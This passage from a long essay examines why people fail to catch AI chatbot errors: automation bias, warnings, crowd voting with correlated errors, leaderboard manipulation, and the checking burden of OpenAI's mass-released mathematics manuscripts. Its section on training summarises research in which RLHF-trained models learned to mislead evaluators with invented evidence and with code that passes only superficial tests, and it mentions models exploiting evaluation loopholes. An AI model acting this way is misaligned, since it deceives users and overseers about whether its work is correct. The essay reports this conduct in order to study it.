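Many people start out with some distrust of machines. In an experiment, 1,059 participants considered a scientist more trustworthy than an AI chatbot and found information about nanoparticles in sunscreen more credible when it came from the scientist. A chatty style may therefore weaken this caution without giving people any new evidence that the answer is right.

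Human experts often hesitate, qualify their advice or say that a question lies outside their field. Shaw argues that these signs prompt the listener to weigh the advice, and that AI gives few of them. But his experiments can't show how much the confident tone contributed, because participants saw only confident versions of the wrong answers.

When Denecke and Gabarron tested medical replies, participants doubted the tentatively worded wrong replies less often than the firm ones, though one of the firm replies made a sweeping claim that was easy to doubt. So a confident tone may hide an error best when the claim is moderate, such as a wrong visa rule or a deadline that is off by a year.

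### Teachers, doctors and researchers

Professionals can leave AI errors uncorrected even in their own field. In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed it came from an AI. Judging pupils' work is part of a teacher's job, so a lack of knowledge can't easily explain the difference. They may have thought the AI had applied the marking standard more strictly than they would, and looked less closely at the work. Or they may have seen that the grade was harsh and been reluctant to overrule it. More careful reading would have helped only in the first case.

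Doctors can also be misled on diagnoses they are competent to make. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 per cent for those whose advice contained no planted errors.

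Not all of that gap comes from doctors failing to use what they knew. The comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores, and the trial had no group without AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the equivalent gap was 40 points, because correct answers raised scores by 25 points and wrong ones lowered them by 15. If the same was true of the doctors, many of those misled by bad advice might have reached the wrong diagnosis without it. Even so, the trial shows that training in AI was not enough to make these doctors reject the planted errors.

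Academic researchers know how to check a citation, and it often takes only a minute. Yet in a 2026 study of ten researchers, only one checked the citations in AI output without being prompted. The group was so small that the true share could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the study is better evidence that checking isn't automatic than of how common it is. Prompting matters because the researchers already knew how to check and needed only a reason to do it at that moment.

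### Warnings

A warning helps people tell wrong answers from right ones only if it makes them more suspicious of the wrong ones than of the right ones. An online experiment with 419 people tested this with genuine answers and answers containing minor or major hallucinations. People who had seen a warning about hallucinations rated both kinds of false answer as less accurate than people who had not seen one, but the two groups' ratings of the genuine answers did not differ significantly. The warning also led to more "dislikes".

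The warning seems to have made people better at telling wrong answers from right ones, which is encouraging. But the experiment asked participants to rate accuracy, so they were already thinking about it. Someone who sees the same warning under every reply for months may stop reading it.

In a separate experiment, 508 people read a chatbot's information about sunscreen, some of them with a disclaimer that its training data were uncertain. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. The result may differ from that of the hallucination warning because only people who saw that warning were told directly that an answer might be false, though the experiments also differed in their topics and in what they measured.

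### Paying people to be right

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants were far more likely to override the chatbot's wrong answers. But they still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and the incentives helped most when it was right.

Because participants received payment and feedback together, we can't tell from the experiment which one helped. This matters because people outside the laboratory may already have an incentive but usually lack feedback. A person with a £600 ticket wants to get the visa rule right, and a patient has an even stronger reason to be careful. In the experiment, a participant who trusted the chatbot on one problem and learned that it was wrong could be more careful on the next, but someone who follows bad legal advice may not find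 out for a year, or may never find out.

### Answering first

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Suppose a shopper works out that the mug costs £1 and then asks a chatbot, which says £2. Because the answers differ, she has a reason to check them, and the quickest way is to add up the prices. If she had seen the chatbot's answer first, nothing would have prompted her to do the sum.

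*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to reduce overreliance on AI suggestions. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. In one version they decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, in another they had to wait for it, and in a third they had to click to see it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people a suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

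The designs also helped people with a high need for cognition more than others. According to Shaw and Nave, people with a low need for cognition are the most likely to accept wrong answers, so the designs probably do least for the people who need them most. They also depend on the person's own first answer being right, or at least different from the AI's. A shopper who quickly and wrongly decides that the mug costs £2, then reads £2 in the chatbot's reply, will become more confident in the wrong answer.

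### Making checks easier

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, a chatbot could offer a check next to its answer. Liao and Sundar gave participants a verification website and concluded that such tools can help people become more sceptical of what a chatbot tells them. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on an experiment with 477 adults and false health advice, adds that only about half of people used the fact-check.

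The people who used the tool may also have been more doubtful to begin with, so some of its apparent benefit may come from caution they already had. The kind of check matters too, since an explanation from another language model can make people catch fewer errors. Even a perfect fact-check would help only the people who open it. If half the people open it and the others catch 20 per cent of errors unaided, as in Shaw and Nave's first study, the overall catch rate would be 60 per cent.

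## What many non-experts can catch together

An error that one reader misses may be obvious to another who has had the illness or knows the town that the answer describes. Readers together might therefore catch many errors that most of them would miss alone, if someone collected their judgements. Readers could vote on whether an answer is right, and a website could go by the majority, or each reader could report any error she notices, and someone could follow up every report.

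### Majority vote

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose that *n* people, an odd number, vote on whether an answer is right. If each of them judges correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the majority judges correctly with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

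where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*, so each term is the probability that exactly *k* people are right. *When the crowd gets it wrong* sets out this formula along with Condorcet's conclusion, now known as the jury theorem: if *q* is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

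If 11 readers are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their judgements are independent, a majority of them (at least six) will be right about 75 per cent of the time.

| Chance that each reader is right | Chance that a majority of 11 is right | Chance that a majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |

If an error misleads most people, a majority vote is more likely to accept it than one person is, and a larger vote is more likely still. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, 76.5 per cent of participants doubted the wrong reply about heartburn, but only 41.7 per cent doubted the one about a headache with disturbed vision. If eleven participants voted independently, and those who rated a reply as neutral voted to accept it, the majority would reject the heartburn reply about 97 per cent of the time and the headache reply only about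 29 per cent of the time. The vote would add little protection against the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, which most people doubt anyway, and would make the mistaken reassurance about the headache look better supported than it is.

Scientific American's *Hive Mind* notes that when a question needs special knowledge, the experts in a crowd can be drowned out by the ignorance of the majority. The article describes work by Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, and his colleagues on recovering the right answer in such cases. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. According to RetailWire, only a third of a group of MIT students knew that it isn't. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

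The researchers also asked people to predict how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. The students expected 23 per cent to say no and a third did, so the method correctly picks "no". It works because people who know the capital is Harrisburg probably also know that many others think it is Philadelphia, while those who believe it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree. MIT News reports that the method made 22.2 per cent fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average.

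The same method might work for the headache example. A reader who knows that disturbed vision can be a warning sign may well guess that most people don't know it. But the method works only if at least a minority of the group know the answer. If nobody in the group has heard that India's Supreme Court recalled its 2022 judgment, they can't learn it from their votes, however those are counted.

### Shared ignorance

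Condorcet also assumed that voters make their mistakes independently. Secret ballots can stop voters from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this isn't enough, because voters often rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. When one of them is wrong, the others are therefore more likely to be wrong too. Two strangers who learned the same outdated first-aid rule at school will accept the same bad advice.

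Statisticians describe the effect with an effective number of voters. If ρ is the average correlation between two readers' errors, then *n* readers are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0, this is simply *n*, and when ρ is 1 the whole crowd is worth one reader. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 readers are worth 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same example and points out that the number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at this correlation a million readers would be worth about 10 as well.

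A correlation of that size is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other, each answered by 100 people. He estimated that ten people's answers are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation between 0.08 and 0.16. The estimate is rough, and because Kohli treated the most common answer as correct, it leaves out any mistake that most of the 100 people made.

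He mainly studied AI models, and found that nine models from seven companies were worth only about two independent judges. When all nine agreed on an answer, they still differed from the human majority 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the models came from different companies. A user who gets the same answer from three companies' chatbots therefore has weaker evidence that it is right than if three independent judges had agreed.

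People seldom allow for correlated errors when they weigh several opinions. *Majority rules* (2019) reviews experiments on this, including one in which participants were told that the forecasters' errors were strongly correlated. Across the different methods, participants failed to take the correlation into account. Someone who sees forty comments endorsing a chatbot's answer will probably treat them as forty independent opinions, even if all forty people got the idea from the same video.

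The effective number has a limit of its own, which *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out. It describes how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question, and this does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose 1,000 readers are each right 60 per cent of the time. On one question in ten they all copy the same person, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation is 0.1, so they are worth about 10 readers. But the majority is almost always right when they judge independently and right 60 per cent of the time when they copy, which comes to

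0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

This is far better than the 75 per cent that 11 independent readers would achieve.

Now suppose that nobody copies, but some questions are more misleading than others. The share of people who get a question right follows a bell curve with an average of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which again gives a correlation of about 0.1. On roughly a quarter of the questions, fewer than half of people are right, and the majority will get almost all of those wrong however many people vote.

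Errors in AI answers are probably more like this, because some, like the reassurance about the headache, mislead far more people than others do. A vote among many people would then get the moderately difficult cases right but fail on the misleading ones.

### Lay crowds against professional fact-checkers

The best evidence that pooling judgments can work comes from news. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to 30 minutes. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans online, who each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading the headline and opening lines, taking about 36 seconds per article. The researchers then averaged the ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

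The three professional fact-checkers all gave the same verdict on only 49 per cent of the articles, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings was 0.62. When lay readers could see who had published each article, the average rating from 22 of them correlated at 0.66 with the average rating from the three fact-checkers.

That comparison favors the crowd, because an average of three ratings varies less than a single rating. If the fact-checkers used the rating scale in similar ways, the crowd would correlate with a single fact-checker at about 0.57, a little below the 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers. That is still close for people who had read only the top of the article.

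Allen and colleagues also found that, given one article that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they had not, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86 per cent of the time (a d′ of about 1.5, if the ratings follow bell curves). The figure was 90 to 92 per cent for articles on which the fact-checkers had agreed unanimously and 74 to 78 per cent for those on which they had disagreed.

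Individual readers often misjudged headlines, but the crowds did well because individual errors partly cancelled out. Including less skilled readers did not make a group of 26 worse. Crowds made up only of people who knew more about politics, or who tended to think more analytically, were not significantly better, but they needed only about half as many members to agree with the fact-checkers as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Ten readers cost about 90 cents per article.

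Allen and colleagues repeated the analysis with four professional journalists as the standard. They also repeated it with headlines that other researchers had chosen, and the crowd did better on those. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* likewise notes that, in recent experiments, even fairly small groups of non-experts have matched the accuracy of experts. But Allen and colleagues' sample did not represent the American population, and they could not inspect how Facebook had picked the articles. They also warn that crowds might do worse when the facts are changing quickly, such as early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

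News is also easier for a crowd to judge than much of what people ask chatbots. Many people know a little about politics and can tell when a headline is far-fetched, so their partial knowledge adds up. But few know that the normal range for a liver test depends on age and sex. The readers in the experiment also did slightly better when they saw the publisher's name, a clue chatbot users don't have because a chatbot's right and wrong answers come from the same source.

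### When one report is enough

A vote throws away the knowledge of a small minority. If readers can report errors, and someone checks each report, a single person who knows better is enough. Let *p* be the chance that a reader notices an error and reports it. The chance that at least one of *n* independent readers does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one of 100 readers catches it is 63 per cent. With 300 readers, it is 95 per cent. Among 1,000 readers, someone will almost certainly catch the error, but a majority vote of the same people would overwhelmingly accept the answer.

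Something like this happened with the mathematical proofs that OpenAI published in February 2026, when specialists found the fault in one of them within six days. They did not need to outvote the readers who had followed the proof without noticing it. But it mattered who the readers were, because a thousand people who have never studied the subject have no chance of finding some errors. The formula hides this if *p* is an average. Suppose 2 per cent of readers can catch the same half of all errors and nobody can catch the rest. The average catch rate is 1 per cent, as before, but 1,000 readers will catch only about half of the errors.

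False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose 5 per cent of readers also report each correct answer, because it surprises them or contradicts something they wrongly believe. With 1,000 readers, each correct answer then gets about 50 reports. If the same share of readers object to something correct in a wrong answer, that answer gets about 50 reports from them and about 10 from readers who spot the real error. Chance alone often changes the total by seven or more, so the number of reports is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

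Someone therefore has to read the reports. If a website publishes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, it will receive about 50,000 mistaken reports and 1,000 accurate ones. Telling them apart requires much of the knowledge that the readers lacked. At one minute per report, assessing all 51,000 would take 850 hours.

Better checkers reduce this burden but do not remove it, because the rarer errors are, the larger the share of warnings that are false. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, had six AI models look for errors in the actions of medical AI agents, programs that retrieve test results and order drugs in patients' records. If one case in a hundred were faulty, only about 25 per cent of even the best model's warnings would be real, rising to 63 per cent if five in a hundred were faulty.

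Reports are easier to sort when they include evidence. Anyone can confirm that a cited volume contains a different case from the one named, but assessing a comment that a dose seems high takes a pharmacist or a reliable reference book. In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, a user who finds a misleading post writes a note with a correction and supporting evidence. The note appears on the post only after a diverse group of users has agreed that it is helpful.

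*Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced people's confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones. YouTube began testing a similar crowdsourced system in June 2024, Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its expert fact-checking programme with one, and TikTok launched its own version that April.

Users of crowdsourced fact-checking systems choose which posts to examine, so some false claims receive far more attention than others. *Trust the crowd* cites research showing that these users more often target claims from people with opposing views. Someone would probably challenge a political falsehood in an AI answer quickly, but hardly anyone has a motive to check whether a reply about painkillers omits the daily limit.

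Allen and colleagues add that organised groups can flood an open reporting system with complaints about accurate articles. They recommend asking randomly chosen people to rate particular items, as pollsters do, so that groups cannot volunteer in large numbers. This would also get people to check dull answers, but it would not provide raters who know what those answers leave out.

### Public votes on chatbot answers

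The largest public vote on AI answers takes place on Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a question and receives two answers, A and B, from unnamed models. She votes that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a famous company. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which AI companies and journalists often cite.

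The votes agree fairly well with expert opinion. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that the site's founders had shown this for their own data. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), a similar site for computer code, two programmers with more than five years' experience rejudged 470 of the public's comparisons without seeing the original votes. One agreed with the public on 80.4 per cent of the comparisons and the other on 86.0 per cent, and they agreed with each other on 83.2 per cent.

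An expert was about as likely to agree with an ordinary voter as with the other expert. But visitors to a site for comparing code may well know how to program, and they could run both programs before voting. A website that exposes its members' phone numbers would still appear to work when run. The experts may also have missed hidden faults, since they had at most ten minutes per comparison.

The voters were also choosing the answer they preferred, and a preferred answer can be wrong. Suppose a man asks about paracetamol on Arena and both replies leave out the daily limit. He votes for the clearer one, and the model that wrote it moves up the ranking. An expert might choose the same reply, but she would also have told him that neither was safe. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes that such votes reward answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that they are factually correct.

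For some subjects, researchers do not rely on the general public to judge AI answers. *SciArena* (2025) treats votes from non-experts as inadequate for comparing AI answers to questions about scientific literature. The site started with 102 researchers, each of whom had written at least two peer-reviewed publications.

Other disputes concern how the Arena ranking is compiled. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best score. This inflates the ranking even if every vote is honest. If a company tests ten equally good versions, random error alone will put the highest score, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above the true value.

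Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed closed models more often than freely downloadable ones and removed fewer of them, so the companies behind closed models received more data about what voters like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues from these findings that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. This claim seems too strong for code that people can run, but plausible for medical or legal answers, where voters have little to judge by except how convincing the answer is.

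The ranking may also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing a handful can change the order of the leading models. A ranking that changes so easily is weak evidence that the top model is better than the next. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that a ranking based on 3,355 judgements by 58 expert-level annotators, mostly graduate students, was substantially more robust than rankings from public votes. A robust ranking can still be wrong, since experts could agree on a mistake.

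### Answers that only one person reads

All these methods need many people to see the same answer. Most chatbot replies go to one person, so *n* = 1 and the formula for a single report gives *p*, that person's own catch rate. The woman in Tennessee who gets the Maine deadline for her lawsuit is the only one who sees that answer, even if thousands of people could have told her it was wrong.

Pooling reports can help when a chatbot repeats a mistake. If it gives the Maine deadline to 1,000 people in Tennessee and 1 per cent of them report it, the company that runs the chatbot will receive about 10 complaints. But the company would have to recognise that ten differently worded conversations contain the same error, and separate them from mistaken complaints. On average, 99 people will have received the wrong deadline before the first report arrives, and correcting the chatbot later won't help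 those who have already relied on that deadline.

Users can also ask other people to check an answer. Some Reddit users, for example, asked a community about AI legal advice before acting on it. But posting an answer and waiting for comments takes effort, so people probably do it mostly with answers they already doubt, which makes the most plausible errors the least likely to be checked this way.

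## Why fewer people can check AI answers as the systems improve

A tenant who shows a chatbot's reply to friends or posts it in a forum still needs someone there who knows enough to spot the mistake. If the mistake is even slightly harder to spot, far fewer people may be able to catch it.

### A model of skill and difficulty

Designers of standardised exams often place candidates and questions on one scale, so that the gap between a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty determines the chance of a right answer. The same formula can describe checkers and errors. If a checker has skill θ and an error has difficulty *b*, she catches it with probability

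1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where exp is the exponential function and *a* sets how sharply her chances improve with skill. When her skill equals the difficulty, she has an even chance whatever the value of *a*. If *a* is 2, one more unit of skill raises her chance to 88 per cent and one unit less lowers it to 12 per cent.

Suppose that skill in a subject follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. The table shows what share of people would have at least an even chance of catching an error. The last column converts that share into a number of people, out of the roughly 1.2 billion who use ChatGPT each week.

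| Difficulty of the error (*b*) | Share with at least an even chance | Number among 1.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 600 million |
| 1 | 16% | 190 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 27 million |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.6 million |
| 4 | 0.003% | 38,000 |

Each step in difficulty is the same size, but the first leaves about one in three of the people who could check the answers before it, while the last leaves about one in forty.

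These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has placed the errors of AI systems on such a scale, and real skill may not follow a bell curve so far from the average. The model also leaves out time and access to sources. A mathematician who would find a mistake in six hours may miss it in six minutes, and a difficult error, such as an invented court case, can become easy to catch when the reader can look up the source. It also represents skill as a single number, but the 38,000 people who could catch a very difficult error in contract law would mostly not be the ones who could catch one in chemistry.

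In the model, AI progress reduces the number of people who can check answers only if the remaining errors are harder to spot or people become less skilled. There is some evidence for both.

### Harder questions

As AI systems improve, people give them more demanding work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Longer work takes more reading to check, and an early mistake may affect everything after it.

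Even the people who write tests for AI have struggled with difficult material. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. A program marks a model's answer by comparing it with a stored one. This takes no mathematical skill, but the mark is reliable only if the problem and the stored answer are correct.

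Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and began a human review. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version released in June addressed errors in 42 per cent of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. Some of the errors may have been small, and all of them were in the test rather than in AI answers, but the specialists who wrote the problems had missed them.

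Checking a claim about open research problems can depend on the knowledge of very few people. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected them. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful but not a breakthrough. Other people could have discovered this by searching the literature, but Bloom knew immediately what the label meant.

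### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

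People need much longer to check such results. If two specialists each needed a week to check one family, the whole release would take 744 weeks of work, or about 16 working years. Mathematicians could share this work if any of them could check any paper, but most can judge only papers close to their own field, and they have other work to do.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its first corrections within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Non-experts can understand a sign error, but noticing this one required following the research-level calculation around it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised 14 more manuscripts,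 repairing proofs and correcting claims. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in mathematical research.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Hardly anyone had had time to read the other manuscripts, so the 17 changed out of 722 are not an error rate.

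Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof that Lean had checked. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, of the University of Connecticut, found even the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. So specialists are choosing what to read, and an error in a manuscript that interests nobody could remain for years.

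Some of the manuscripts are also badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Editors have long rejected papers for bad writing without checking them, but that shortcut may fail with these manuscripts because a badly written one can still contain a correct proof.

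Only about 42 per cent of the results have complete Lean proofs, which leaves more than 200 families without one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

Weeks later, specialists were still uncertain about some of the best-known results. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had spared him technical complications in his own work. But the proof had not yet passed a check, and he did not know whether anyone understood it. If Kim builds on it and it turns out to be wrong, his own results may fail too, as three manuscripts did because of one sign error.

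OpenAI handled its next results differently. On 26 October it announced three more, one of them a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems. According to Век, the specialists Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams will organise the checking. Impagliazzo and Paturi helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI also published the proof and a Lean version so others can examine them.

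Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept private all 1,147 pages of the third result, a proof about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding it protects other researchers from a large amount of doubtful work, but it also prevents anyone else from looking for a mistake. More than three people could probably check the first proof and more than five the second, but the small size of the groups chosen suggests how few people have both the knowledge and the time.

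In an open letter, the three specialists ask, among other things, how mathematicians should credit colleagues who check and explain AI results. Credit could affect the number of checkers as much as skill does. A young researcher who spends a year confirming that an AI's proof is correct may get little credit for it when she applies for a job.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two computer scientists, take the most pessimistic view. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted only after people have read, criticised and reused its proof. DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) applies this argument to the October release and concludes that a flood of manuscripts guarantees that people will not be able to separate good results from bad fast enough. "Guarantees" seems too strong, since mathematicians can ignore most of the manuscripts and Lean can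 check many. But attention is limited, and demand for it is growing beyond the October release too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Some of that rise may come from authors becoming more open about using it.

### Errors that training leaves behind

AI companies train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. RLHF can discourage only the errors that raters notice.

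As a result, a reader as skilled as the raters encounters fewer errors but can catch a smaller share of them. The same would happen to someone checking legal answers if invented court cases became rarer.

Training may also make errors harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. After training with human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

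The trained models had learned to support wrong answers about a passage with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Some of their programs passed the simple tests an evaluator would think of but failed more thorough ones. The researchers had not asked for this, but convincing answers earned higher ratings whether or not they were right, so training reinforced them.

Wen and colleagues used models far weaker than current ones and gave the evaluators little time, so the size of the effect may be quite different today. Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematical problems with known answers, where a persuasive style does not improve the score. But a model can learn to pass these checks without doing the task properly. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

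Mathematicians have seen similar patterns in newer systems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes proofs that cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or that bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved about eight of the ten problems in First Proof's first round, but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". He contrasts them with students, who make errors unintentionally. His account fits Wen's result but doesn't show that human ratings are the cause, because any author is most likely to go wrong at a difficult step.

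### Paying specialists to rate answers

AI companies have hired better raters, as one would expect if ordinary raters can no longer see what is wrong with the answers. When OpenAI prepared ChatGPT in 2021 and 2022, it used workers in Kenya to label violent and abusive text. *Time* reported in January 2023 that they took home less than $2 an hour. The work was distressing, but recognising a violent passage took no professional training.

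By 2025, companies were recruiting doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers to judge AI answers and write test questions and marking criteria. Mercor, a firm that finds such people for AI developers, said that year its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models for training its systems.

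These pay rates don't measure how much harder checking has become. A former banker in New York would refuse Kenyan wages even for easy work, and many of the specialists produce examples for the models to learn from rather than look for errors. The companies' decision to hire specialists is better evidence. Untrained raters would have been much cheaper, so the companies presumably found that untrained ratings were no longer good enough for some subjects.

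Specialist raters help the people who use chatbots, because a doctor can get the company to correct an omission that no patient would have reported. But once a model has been trained on doctors' ratings, the medical errors that remain will tend to be those that doctors missed too, and patients are unlikely to catch those.

### Losing the skill, or never learning it

So far the errors have changed in difficulty while people's skill has stayed the same. But people who leave a task to AI get less practice at it, and practice is how most people learn to spot mistakes.

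The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), they compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the system arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

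The drop is worrying because the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. When the AI system misses a growth, the patient depends on the skill that seems to have declined. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Critics pointed out that the centres were doing many more colonoscopies after the system arrived, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. The study also covered only about three months before and three months after the system arrived, so it can't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

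Beginners who use AI may never learn to check its answers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working at Anthropic, asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, that half averaged 50 per cent and the other half 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

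Programmers who asked the assistant to explain the library did much better in the quiz than those who let it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The experiment was also small and tested knowledge immediately after a single short session. It can't show whether programmers who use AI every day for a year fall behind, or whether they learn other things that matter more.

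In the model, a modest loss of skill matters most for difficult errors. If everyone's skill fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, the number of people with an even chance of catching an error of difficulty 1 would fall by a third, from 190 million to 127 million. At difficulty 3, it would fall by more than half, from 1.6 million to 690,000. Most people who can catch these harder errors are specialists, whose skill depends on years of practice that AI may replace.

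### A legal duty to employ competent people

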